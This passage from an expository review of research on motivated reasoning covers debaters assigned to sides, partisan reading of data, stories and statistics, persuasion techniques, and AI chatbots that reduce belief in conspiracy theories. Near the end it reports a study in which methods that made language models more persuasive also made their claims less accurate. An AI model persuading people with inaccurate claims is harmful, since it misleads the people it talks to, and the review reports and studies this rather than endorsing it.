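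Some of the questions were about facts that would help one side. For a debate about whether to regret free movement within the European Union, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks. They also estimated the probability that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, which their own speaking skill could not affect.

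Before anyone knew the topics, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After the 15 minutes, debaters arguing for a motion rated facts that favoured it 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did, and they were 5.9 points more confident that the motion would win elsewhere. The adjudicators, who had no side to defend, fell in between, so a typical debater had moved by about half the gap. After an hour of debate, the gap on facts was still 5.1 points, although the debaters could now list more arguments for the other side. Most of the gap remained on the second day of the online competitions.

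These results are a problem for the simple model of Omar and the tram. In that model the distortion is s/(2L), so if a mistake could lose someone only the prize, a prize ten times larger should shrink the gap to a tenth. At the online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues varied the prize between 5 and 50 euros. The gap on facts was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The model predicts a fall of 6.8 points, and the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 5.4. The gap in confidence did drop, from 9.0 points to 5.0, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish the model's prediction from no effect.

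The timing of the offer may explain this. Debaters saw the amount next to each question, after they had spent 15 minutes persuading themselves of their side and could do little to reverse the effect. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the bias arose partly because debaters thought of more arguments for their own side and then did not allow for this imbalance. This is close to Kunda's simplest account, in which a wish affects only the question a person asks. Debaters with more years of experience showed less than half the bias of the others on facts, but experience did not reduce the bias in confidence.

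Debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side also earned higher scores from the adjudicators. That fits Trivers's proposal that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others, though a debater who thought of excellent arguments would both believe more strongly in their side and score better. Debaters were rewarded for winning, and their teammates did not demand sincere agreement. The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory experiments. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked especially divisive topics, and that journals may have preferred striking results.

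### Are clever partisans more biased?

People aren't randomly assigned to political parties, so any study of partisans has to account for the other ways Democrats and Republicans differ. In the most influential attempt, *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) gave people a small table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. Some read that the study was about a skin cream, others that it was about a gun-control ban.

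Reading such a table correctly takes some effort. Suppose crime fell in 200 cities with a ban and rose in 70, while it fell in 100 cities without a ban and rose in 20. Crime then fell in 74% of the cities with a ban and in 83% of those without one, so the cities with a ban did worse. The ban can still look successful because the 200 stands out. People who are good with numbers are more likely to work out the percentages.

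More numerate people did better at interpreting the data when it was about skin cream. When it was about gun control, the answers split along party lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate people. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate partisans use their skill selectively. On this account, a supporter of gun control who is good at arithmetic likes the first impression the figures give and stops there, while an equally skilled opponent dislikes it, does the division and finds the flaw. If so, teaching people statistics could make political disputes about facts worse.

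Later studies have mostly not reproduced this pattern. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, describe a 2021 replication by Persson and colleagues with 3,000 participants, which found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the political split. Yu and Opfer's own data showed no consistent tendency either. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and other pandemic topics and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how well they read the tables.

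After earlier studies failed to find the effect, Kahan and a co-author replied that detecting it requires a large sample that represents ordinary Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) used such a sample in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable, and tested five topics, including gun control. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether it did or not. On gun control, this advantage was 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate, the reverse of the claimed effect, though the difference could be chance.

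Loyalty, or something that goes with it, does seem to affect how people read a table of data, but there is little support for the claim that it affects cleverer people more. That claim may still be true of some topics. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) reports that people with higher cognitive ability are generally better at judging news, including news that contradicts their own positions, but that on some complex topics higher ability goes with more motivated judgement. However, when results are split by topic, a few odd ones are to be expected by chance. Of the five topics that Stagnaro and colleagues used, only taxation showed a pattern similar to Kahan's, and it was not statistically significant.

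How much people value being rational may also affect their beliefs. In the first study in *Pro‐Science Beliefs* (Yilmaz and Ståhl, 2025), conservatives who were better at analytic thinking held fewer scientifically supported beliefs if they cared little about being rational, and more if they cared a lot. The second study did not reproduce the main result on science beliefs, so this is at most tentative evidence.

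### The trouble with prior beliefs

Even the 9.3 points may not come from loyalty, because prior knowledge can look like motivated reasoning here, as it could with the invented enzyme deficiency. Someone who has read several good studies in which gun bans reduced crime has reason to recheck a table that seems to show the opposite, whichever party she supports. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand objected to Kahan's interpretation on these grounds, arguing that the most numerate people may be guided by their prior beliefs about the topic rather than by their identity.

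When Stagnaro and colleagues asked about prior beliefs and controlled for them, the effect of politics fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1, and agreement with a person's prior beliefs added a separate 6 points. But prior beliefs are hard to measure well, and if a survey question captures them only roughly, some of their influence will look like the influence of politics. Yu and Opfer found Kahan's pattern when they sorted people by prior attitude instead of political outlook, which favours the objection. Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same pattern and didn't find it.

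Prior beliefs are a weaker explanation when people change their minds in the direction opposite to the evidence. In *When the Shot Backfires*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2025) ran two experiments in which 1,576 people read research abstracts. The abstracts either all said that violent video games increase aggression or all said that they have no effect. People who rarely played such games moved towards whatever they had read. Heavy players kept their view that the games are harmless. After reading that the games increase aggression, the heaviest players came to believe that the games reduce it.

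A heavy player has years of experience with these games and may reasonably give little weight to a few abstracts. But a strong prior should only make her view shift less. For it to shift away from the abstracts' conclusion, she would have to be reacting to the insult or hold the odd belief that researchers are more likely to report harm when there is none. Even so, nobody assigned people to play for thousands of hours, and the researchers list several threats that the abstracts pose at once, including threats to a player's freedom, to her self-image and to gamers as a group. The experiments don't show which of these caused the shift.

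### Thaler's design

A neater solution is to give people a message that should have no effect on a reasonable person, whatever she believed beforehand. Thaler (2020) did this in *The Fake News Effect*. One question gave the American murder rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants answered with the median of their beliefs, the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

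Suppose a Republican guesses 60, meaning that she thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below 60. She then reads "The answer is greater than your previous guess of 60." The message comes either from True News, which is always right, or from Fake News, which is always wrong, and she has to say how likely it is that the source was True News. True News sends this message if the answer is above 60, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below 60. She considers these equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message gives her no evidence about its source. The same reasoning applies to a Democrat who guessed 45 and gets a message about 45.

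If she nevertheless trusts "greater" more than she would have trusted "less", a difference in prior beliefs about murder can't be the reason. Thaler's model adds one term to Bayes' rule:

log odds of True News after the message = log odds before + φ × (how much more attractive the message is if true than if false)

The number φ is a person's susceptibility to motivated reasoning, and it is zero for someone who follows Bayes' rule.

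Thaler analysed 987 people, of whom 897 preferred one of the two main American parties. On nine political topics, these partisans rated messages that suited their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6. The gap was clearly above zero on eight of the nine topics, and it was larger for stronger partisans. Ratings on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. A replication a year later confirmed the results. If the ratings lay evenly around 50%, a gap of 9.1 points would mean that people treated a message's fit with their party as evidence that it was true, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. This is weak evidence, but a person who adds it to every news item she reads will end up with beliefs that are far from the truth.

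On the political topics, people rated Fake News 6 points higher than True News. Their guesses already tended to be wrong in the direction they liked, so true messages usually pointed back the other way, while false ones pointed further in the direction they liked.

The design depends on people reporting their real median. If our Republican thought 65 was the best guess but said 60 to sound moderate, "greater" really would be more likely to be true by her own estimate. Thaler checked for such problems and thinks they are unlikely to explain the results.

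It is harder to rule out that participants were cheering for their own side. They earned points for accurate ratings, which gave them a chance at a $10 bonus, and the penalty had the same squared form as Omar's. But someone whose honest rating was 50% and who gave 54.5% instead lost only about 0.2 points, or a fifth of a cent. Almost anyone would give up that much to support their party. The design removes the influence of prior beliefs very well, but it can't show that people who called a message true had come to believe it.

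### Party or values?

"Politically motivated" could mean that people are loyal to a party or that they care about something the party stands for. In the United States, the two go together so closely that they are hard to tell apart. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two motives in Germany, which has more parties, using samples of 446 and 1,359 people.

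Participants judged 20 factual claims about climate and energy or about migration and security. The correct verdict suited the left for half of the claims and the right for the other half. For example, accepting the true claim that an electric car takes more energy to build than one with a combustion engine suits the right. Rejecting the false claim that emissions per person are much lower in Germany than in China suits the left.

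Stolp and colleagues measured accuracy as d', the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory. For bias they made a new index:

b' = z(share correct where the right answer suits the right) − z(share correct where it suits the left)

Someone who judges 8 out of 10 claims correctly when the truth suits the right and 5 out of 10 when it suits the left has a b' of about 0.84, a bias to the right. Someone who gets 6 or 7 out of 10 correct on each side might be just as accurate overall and have no bias. b' differs from the criterion c because a tendency to call every claim true would not by itself produce a high b', as long as each side has equal numbers of true and false claims.

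In the larger sample, people who knew more about politics were very slightly more biased (the correlation between knowledge and the size of the bias was 0.15), and education made no difference. So these results support neither the view that bias comes from ignorance nor a strong form of Kahan's view. People biased to the right on climate also tended to be biased to the right on migration, but the correlation was moderate (0.35).

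Stolp and colleagues conclude that bias comes more from values than from party loyalty. When they controlled only for age and sex, people whose party was one standard deviation further to the right had, on average, a bias 0.53 standard deviations further to the right. When they added questions about values to the model, that figure dropped to 0.18. Age, sex and values together explained 45% of the differences in bias between people, and adding party raised this only to 47%.

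This conclusion seems too strong. The questions on values asked whether people worry that more and more foreigners are coming into the country, and whether they worry about climate change. Those topics are close to the topics of the claims, so it isn't surprising that the responses predict people's answers about the claims better than a party label does. The beliefs could also cause the worry, since someone who believes alarming facts about the climate has good reason to worry about it.

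The finding that politics predicts b' results partly from how the researchers chose the claims, because they generally kept a claim only if people's political orientation predicted whether they judged it correctly. And b' may reflect what people have heard instead of how they reason. A Green voter whose newspaper often reports on Arctic ice will know more facts about it without any motivated reasoning. Stolp and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't identify the mechanism. The measure of accuracy was also unreliable. Its internal consistency in the first sample was only 0.23 out of 1, compared with 0.65 for bias, so the weak correlations between accuracy and bias don't mean much.

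### What happens when correct answers pay

If partisans give false answers only to support their side, paying them for the truth should bring their answers together. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bullock and colleagues, which found that paying for accuracy to some extent reduces the differences between partisans' survey answers.

The amount by which payment shrinks the partisan gap is not a reliable measure of how much of the gap was pretence. Suppose Democrats and Republicans differ by 20 percentage points on some question without payment and by 8 points with it. The 12-point drop might come from people who knew the answer all along. But payment may also have made some people think harder, and others may, as Levy warns, have given the answer they expected the experimenter to reward. The remaining 8 points may also include some pretence, because some people may value a show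 of loyalty more than the dollar on offer.

The timing of the payment offer can narrow this down. In 2018 Khanna and Sood used tables like Kahan's and announced the payment only after people had seen the numbers. An offer that late can't change how people first look at the table, so it mainly affects whether they report what they found. An offer made beforehand can change both. A study that used both timings could estimate how much of the gap comes from each, at least if people can't go back to the table.

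Payment should also matter less when an answer doesn't express support for a side. A debater who overestimates how many Britons dislike the Schengen Area wins no approval by writing it on a survey form, and the larger prize left the gap on facts as wide as before. By contrast, partisans who say that the economy did badly under the other side's president are taking a political side, even if only a pollster hears them. The small gap in the debaters' answers is therefore probably mostly belief, while the much larger gaps in ordinary opinion polls probably contain a good deal of pretence.

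### Which explanations each design leaves standing

| Design | Could people be pretending? | Could prior knowledge explain the result? | What was the motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging lines aloud in a group | Yes, since the group hears every answer | No, but the group's answers are themselves evidence | Approval, mixed with trust in the others |
| Debating an assigned side | Unlikely, since honest answers to obscure questions pay | No, since chance decides the sides | Winning the debate |
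| Reading tables about policy | Yes, where accuracy earns nothing | Yes, in part | Party or values |
| Rating True News and Fake News | Yes, since cheering is almost free | No, if people report their real median | Party or values |
| Judging claims that suit the left or right | Yes | Yes, through what people have read and heard | Values or party, with no way to tell cause from effect |

Approval is the likely motive only in the line-judging experiments, where people had the most reason to pretend. The debates give the best evidence that a motive can change private belief, but nobody in them earned approval for believing anything. Researchers could test whether approval changes private belief by altering the debates slightly. They could keep the random sides and the paid survey, tell the debaters about the payment before they prepare, and have some spend the 15 minutes with teammates who warmly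 support their side and others with teammates who don't care. If the first group's paid answers moved further, and the teammates had offered no extra arguments, approval would be the most likely cause.

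## How much do stories and feelings add to the evidence?

Even if nobody had cared what Nora ate, her belief about bread would still have made a good story and comforted her. Stories are harder to test than approval in one respect, because they nearly always contain some evidence. Nora's includes the drop in her headaches, which is some evidence for her belief. To find out what the storytelling adds, researchers have to compare a story with plain facts on the same subject, or tell a story that contains no evidence.

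### Getting lost in a story

The usual explanation of why stories persuade is narrative transportation, which the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock described in 2000. A transported reader gives the story her full attention, pictures its scenes and feels for its characters. Because she is putting her effort into following the plot, she has less left for finding fault. She may also not want to interrupt the experience, and a story often contains no explicit claim she could dispute.

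Green and Brock had students read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed ended up with beliefs that better fitted the story, and they marked fewer passages when asked to pick out anything that rang false. It made little difference whether they thought the story was fact or fiction. We would expect these results if absorption reduces counterargument. But readers who already agreed with the story's message may also have found it easier to get absorbed.

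The measured effect of a story depends on what it is compared with. In 2016 Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled 37 comparisons between people who had received a story and people who hadn't, and found an average correlation of 0.17 between receiving a story and believing what it suggested. That accounts for about 3% of the variation in belief. The figure includes the effect of any evidence in the stories, since people who received no story didn't receive that evidence either.

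Stories do worse when compared with statistics. In a 2015 meta-analysis of health messages, Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do. Nan (2026), in *Vaccine communication*, describes another meta-analysis, in which health stories had a small effect overall. Audio and video stories influenced attitudes and behaviour, but printed ones had no significant effect. Nan also describes an experiment with messages about HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. People felt more at risk after a message that combined a story with statistics than after one that used either alone.

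Some direct comparisons find no difference between stories and plain facts. Van Eck and van der Meer (2025), in *Narratives of hope and concern?*, showed 882 Americans a blog post by an invented climate scientist. In one version he described a heat wave that closed his children's school, and in the other he reported that heat waves are now three times as frequent as in the 1960s. Readers of the two versions found him equally credible, at 4.97 on a 7-point scale, and rated the risk from climate change at 4.83 after the story and 4.78 after the facts. With samples of this size, a true advantage for the story of more than about a quarter of a point would be surprising. The story was only a paragraph long, so a film or a novel might do better. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that corrections of misinformation worked no better when told as stories than when stated plainly.

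A story can also affect only the people who read it. In *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026) offered 548 people a choice between a short story, a piece of journalism and a fact sheet, all favourable to migrants. The less people liked refugees, the more often they chose the fact sheet. A second experiment with 1,023 people didn't show this clearly, although the pattern held when the researchers combined the two experiments. The fact sheet's summary also mentioned pay and the economy, so its subject may have appealed to these readers more than its format did.

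### A day later

People rarely act on information as soon as they get it, and stories have a clear advantage over statistics after a delay. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) compared the effects of the two immediately and after a day. Participants guessed how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of a product was positive, and accurate guesses improved their chance of winning $30. They knew that every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible first guess was 50%.

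For one product they then read a statistic, for example that 4 out of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another they read about a single review and the experience behind it, such as Justin's evening of stale fish and rude service. For a third they got no further information.

If we ignore the details of Justin's meal, these two examples justify almost exactly the same guess. When a product has a great many reviews, and k of the n reviews in a random sample are positive, the right guess is

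(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Four out of 13 gives 5 ÷ 15, or one third. A single negative review gives 1 ÷ 3.

At first, the statistics moved people's guesses by an average of 20.6 percentage points and the stories by 18.3, both close to what the ratings justified. A day later, the effect of the statistics had fallen by 73%, to 5.6 points, and that of the stories by 32%, to 12.3.

These figures suggest how someone could change her mind overnight without learning anything new. Suppose she hears a statistic that points one way and a story that points the other, and their effects add up. At first she leans about 2 points towards the statistic, but by the next day she leans nearly 7 points towards the story.

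The cause seems to be memory more than emotion. When asked what they remembered, 61% of people correctly recalled that they had read a story and whether it was good or bad news, compared with 27% for statistics. Emotionally neutral stories were still recalled much better than statistics, at 49%. Graeber and colleagues argue that one statistic is easily confused with another, whereas a story like the one about Justin's sushi is not. In support of this, the gap between stories and statistics widened as they raised the number of products from one to three and then to six. Asking people to imagine a typical review when they read a statistic made its effect last longer, even though the review was made up. Among people who recalled the information correctly, the gap between stories and statistics nearly disappeared.

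So a story may influence what people believe without being especially persuasive. It can be ordinary evidence that they remember after forgetting better evidence. Nora could read that headaches like hers often ease by themselves, along with a forum post by a man whose migraines stopped when he gave up bread. Even if she weighs both correctly that evening, a week later she may remember only the man's story.

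### Stories that contain no evidence

In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) tested whether a story adds anything beyond its evidence. They gave people information that should have had no effect on them, as Thaler did with True News and Fake News.

The 1,500 participants estimated what share of analysts had a good opinion of each of four invented companies, and again 50% was the sensible first guess. For each company, they saw one analyst's recommendation. For two companies, it came with a paragraph of praise or criticism, such as an account of how brilliant the managers were. Participants then learned whether the analyst had been talking about that company or a different one. If it was a different one, they should have gone back to 50%.

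After an irrelevant recommendation without a story, people's guesses were only 1.3 points from 50%, in the direction of the recommendation. With a story, they were 4.2 points away. The story therefore added about 3 points, although everyone had passed a test on how to treat irrelevant information. It added about as much when people knew before reading it that it was irrelevant. Most of the effect came from people who admitted that the story had influenced them, so knowing about the influence wasn't enough to undo it.

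Musolff and colleagues think that a story makes people imagine a good or bad company, and that this image remains when they discard the recommendation. If so, a neutral story should have less effect. In a further experiment, neutral stories added only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. The comparable figure for stories with praise or criticism was 2.4 points, but by a rough calculation from the reported results, the difference between the two could also be chance. The researchers' conclusion that neutral wording eliminates the effect is therefore too strong.

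Three points isn't much, but the paragraphs were bland and the companies fictional. Stories that people have helped to build may be harder to give up. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, describe an experiment in which people read case studies suggesting that those who enjoy risk make better firefighters. Participants still believed this after learning that the case studies were made up, especially if they had first explained why it might be true. Their explanations still seemed sensible and had never depended on the case studies being real.

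### Feelings as a shortcut

People often judge how dangerous or useful something is by whether they have a good or bad feeling about it, a habit psychologists call the affect heuristic. In a 2000 experiment, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high tended to rate the risks as lower, though they had learned nothing about the risks. If anything, high benefits should suggest higher risks, since people usually keep using a dangerous technology only if it is very useful. The ratings make more sense if the information made people like the technology and they then judged its risks by that feeling.

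But feelings can change while beliefs stay the same. Professor Wilson's blog post also came in hopeful, frightened and neutral versions. Readers rated the frightened version more emotionally intense than the neutral one (4.55 against 3.87 on a 7-point scale), but their ratings of the risk from climate change hardly differed (4.86 and 4.76). Many of them had probably settled their views on climate change long before, and one scientist's fear gave them little reason to change their minds. Van Eck and van der Meer found that readers thought Wilson more credible when he told his personal story with optimism than when he told it without emotion. They conclude that scientists should match their tone to their format, but the credibility result was one of many comparisons, and a frightened story had no such clear advantage.

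A claim can also feel true because it is easy to take in or sounds familiar. According to Lee and Albarracín, repetition makes both accurate and inaccurate claims more convincing, particularly to people who are distracted. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) cites experiments in which people found trivia statements truer when they appeared with a photograph that proved nothing. Images also made both true and false headlines seem more accurate. In signal detection terms, this looks mainly like a lower criterion, as with the fact-checker whose employer praised her for passing articles.

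Comfort might work differently, because it gives a person a reason to want one particular answer. The best evidence comes from experiments with electric shocks. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Jan Engelmann and colleagues had people identify patterns on a screen, some of which meant that a shock might follow. Participants earned money for correct answers, and their answers had no influence on the shock, so they could gain only a little peace of mind from a mistake. They were worse at recognising the patterns that signalled a possible shock.

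The same thing happened when a pattern threatened a loss of money, but not when it promised a gain. Fear seems to distort people's answers more than hope does, which fits Nora's dread of a tumour and suggests that people don't simply see what they want to see. The distortion was also larger when the patterns were harder to make out.

Paying people more for accuracy helped only when they could get a clearer view by trying harder. Omar's model doesn't include this condition, because in it any increase in the penalty for error gives people a reason to move closer to the evidence.

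### Seven persuasion techniques

In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) tested seven techniques that propagandists and advertisers use, including insults, slogans and appeals to experts. The 5,121 participants came from Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Each person read eight short statements about climate change, four true and four false. Three statements used plain language, and the other five each used a different technique. After each statement, participants rated their agreement with its main claim from 1 to 6.

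On average, the techniques backfired, lowering agreement by 0.10 points (0.06 standard deviations). The truth of a claim had a far larger effect, as people agreed with true claims 1.19 points more than with false ones. The techniques reduced agreement with true claims by 0.15 points and had no significant effect on agreement with false ones.

The average hides large differences between techniques. The table gives the change in agreement compared with plain wording. The last column shows how much each technique narrowed the gap in agreement between true and false claims, which was 1.27 points with plain wording.

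| Technique | Example | True claims | False claims | Gap narrows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | Renowned scientists are confident of it | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |
| False either-or choice | There are two options and no middle ground | −0.11 | +0.09 | 0.21 |
| Name-calling | Only paid lobbyists disagree | −0.35 | −0.17 | 0.18 |
| Appeal to popularity | 99% of people already know it | −0.07 | +0.01 | 0.09 |
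| Casting doubt | People who deny it lack basic knowledge | −0.11 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Conversation-stopper | It's that simple | −0.25 | −0.19 | 0.05 |
| Loaded language | It is foolish to think otherwise | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.01 |

Conversation-stoppers made people more reluctant to agree with any claim, true or false. An appeal to authority was more harmful because it narrowed the gap between agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones by almost a fifth. Name-calling also narrowed the gap, but by making people agree less with true claims. Bruns and colleagues found significant differences between true and false claims for appeals to authority, name-calling and the false either-or choice, but not for the other four techniques.

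Scientists' support helped false claims but not true ones, even though people had room to agree more with the true ones. Only about 29% of answers to plainly worded true claims were already at the top of the scale. Perhaps Europeans already know that climate scientists think human activity is warming the planet, so hearing it again tells them nothing. Hearing that renowned scientists reject the link to carbon dioxide would be new information, if it were true. On this reading, the appeal to authority works as false evidence, and people who trust it are responding to that evidence rather than to style.

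The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of propaganda. The researchers inserted each technique into a standard text, which made the texts longer (65 words on average, compared with 42) and harder to understand than the plain versions. A skilled propagandist would write something smoother. Some of the true and false labels are also debatable. One of the "false" claims was that we can't cut emissions enough without a significant impact on the economy, which depends partly on a forecast and partly on what counts as significant.

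Bruns and colleagues also report that people with extreme views on climate change reacted more strongly to the techniques than moderates did. Part of this may be due to how they measured reactions. For each person, they took the size of the difference, in either direction, between average agreement with the statements that used a technique and average agreement with those that didn't. A firm believer in climate science might give every true claim a 6 and every false one a 1, whatever the wording. If two of her three plain statements are true and two of the other five are, her averages are 4.3 and 3.0. This difference of 1.3 points would count as a reaction even though the techniques had no effect on her. A moderate who gives true claims a 4 and false ones a 3 would show a difference of only 0.3.

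### Facts and style in conversations with AI

Language models can produce facts, stories and sympathy, which makes them useful for testing which of these changes minds. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it, and their belief dropped considerably. This surprised anyone who thought such beliefs exist to meet social or emotional needs. But the chatbot was also polite, patient and fluent, so its facts might not have caused the drop.

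In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied why talking to an AI model lowers belief in conspiracy theories by removing the possible reasons one at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the model to inform people without trying to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points. When they told it to persuade without using facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

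Without facts, the model's replies still included the claim that the theory was false. They also contained far more stories and metaphors than in the standard conversation (1.8 standard deviations more) and more appeals to empathy. Some of the 3.8-point drop may have had causes other than these, because people in a second experiment who chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, still lowered their ratings by 1.4 points.

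Other changes made no clear difference. Belief fell by 13.8 points when the model kept its answers short, by 11.9 when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, and by 9.1 when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds. The persuasion therefore didn't depend on hiding the AI's purpose. In the second experiment, which used a newer model, a single message lowered belief by 11.8 points and a full conversation by 14.6. These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points in the first experiment and nearly 5 in the second, so being polite or talking at length may still add a few points.

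The gap between 10.9 and 3.8 is strong evidence that the facts mattered, but it doesn't prove that stories can't do more. GPT-4 invented its stories on the spot for a stranger, and a good novelist might do better. People also rated their belief immediately after the conversation, and the effect of statistics, at least, fades fast. Nobody paid them for accuracy, so some may have lowered their ratings out of politeness. But politeness alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because people could be just as polite in the version without facts.

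The second experiment also asked people how many of those close to them had agreed with the theory. If friends' approval sustains such beliefs, people with many agreeing friends should have been harder to persuade, but Costello and colleagues found no reliable sign of this. Even among the quarter with the most agreement around them, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points more than a chat about something else. The best estimate is that someone whose whole circle agreed would change her mind about half as much as someone whose friends had never agreed, but it is very imprecise, and the data are compatible both with a much bigger difference and with none. The experiment therefore shows that people with like-minded friends respond to facts, but not how much their friends' agreement weakens that response.

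Facts also persuade people more than stories do on ordinary political questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Of the strategies they gave the models, which included storytelling, the most persuasive was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate. A participant can rarely check a dozen claims mid-conversation, so she responds to what looks like evidence. She may respond sensibly to what she has heard and still end up further from the truth.

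A conversation full of good facts also doesn't prepare people for the next false claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, people believed less misinformation after talking to an AI, but they showed no lasting improvement in telling true from false on their own.

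## When are approval, stories and feelings themselves evidence?

Approval from neurologists would give Nora some evidence about bread, because they would disapprove of a bad diagnosis. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that the opinions of ordinary friends and neighbours are often evidence too. In *Bad Beliefs*, Levy (2022) tries to explain why people reject vaccines or climate science even though they can easily find out what the experts think. He argues that most of them reason well from misleading evidence. They are like a tourist who reads maps correctly but gets lost because pranksters have altered the map from the tourist office.

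Levy's argument relies mainly on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable other evidence is or how other people have responded to it. Someone who can't assess a climate model can still see that her neighbours aren't worried. She may also trust them more than distant scientists, because people who share her values have less reason to exploit her. Levy thinks social approval can bear on whether a belief is true, which some philosophers deny, and that people look to their group mainly to get things right, not just to fit in.

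Some apparent bias looks more sensible on this account. In 2002, Maoz and colleagues showed Israeli Jews a real draft of a peace proposal. They liked it less when told that Palestinians had written it, although it came from the Israeli side. That could be plain hostility, but it is reasonable to ask who drafted a treaty, because nobody can foresee all its consequences.

The account works less well for Republicans who vowed in early 2016 never to support Donald Trump and later did. Levy suggests that they were asking themselves what people like them believed. This was unclear while the party had many candidates, but as Trump's rivals dropped out, it became clear that people like them supported Trump. But the party would probably have rallied behind whoever won the nomination, so its support was poor evidence that he was fit for office.

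Deference to other people also can't explain the results of experiments that assign motives at random. The debaters came to believe in their side even though they knew it had been assigned at random and nobody they trusted had told them it was right. So even if Levy is right about many everyday cases, some cases are still motivated reasoning.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose four people each judge a claim, and each is right 70% of the time whether the claim is true or false. A yes from any of them is then 7/3 times as likely if the claim is true. If their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, these likelihood ratios multiply. Starting from even odds, four yeses give

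(7 ÷ 3)⁴ ≈ 30

So the odds are about 30 to 1, a credence of 97%. But if three of the four copy the first, they would repeat her yes even if she were wrong. Their agreement adds no evidence, and the odds stay at 7 to 3, or 70%.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman used this point to argue that followers who accept whatever their guru says add no weight to the guru's claims. Levy replies that hardly anyone is such a follower. Even young children will reject an implausible claim from a parent if a stranger offers a more plausible one. Selective followers do add some weight, but only a little if they repeat false claims almost as often as true ones. If each of the three followers repeats 95% of the leader's true claims and 80% of her false ones, their agreement raises the odds that a claim is true from 7:3 (70%) to about 3.9:1 (80%).

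Unanimous agreement among twenty such followers could be strong evidence, taking the odds to about 73 to 1. But that works only if the listener would have heard from anyone who disagreed. If the claim is false, about four of the twenty should disagree. If they say yes anyway for fear of losing their friends, the listener will hear twenty yeses whether or not the claim is true, and should learn nothing from them.

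On the numbers used earlier, Nora's headaches alone support a credence of about 0.14 that bread was the cause. Suppose four friends had each concluded that bread was her problem, with 70% accuracy and without relying on each other or on the headache record she had already counted. Their agreement would raise her credence to 0.83, not far below her actual 0.9. If only one friend had worked it out and the other three had adopted the idea, their agreement would raise her credence to 0.28. If the friends would have been delighted to have her join them whether or not bread caused her headaches, their delight should leave her credence at 0.14.

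Stories can mislead in a similar way. The man on the forum whose migraines stopped when he gave up bread may be reporting a real case. But people whose migraines continued have less reason to post about it, so Nora could expect to find a story like his even if bread rarely causes headaches. A story about a patient a researcher picked at random would be better evidence, even if it were dull.

### Do people check what they hear?

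The value of agreement depends on how well people filter what they hear. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for this filtering. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people can move without fear of collisions only because everyone is paying a little attention to everyone else.

People guard against misinformation partly by judging its source. A reliable informant has to know the truth and be willing to share it, and by the age of three children already prefer informants who are kind and have been accurate. People also check what they hear against what they already believe. If Lucy says that Gil is only 22, and her listener thought he was a doctor, the listener has to doubt either Lucy's claim or that Gil is a doctor, because medical training takes many years.

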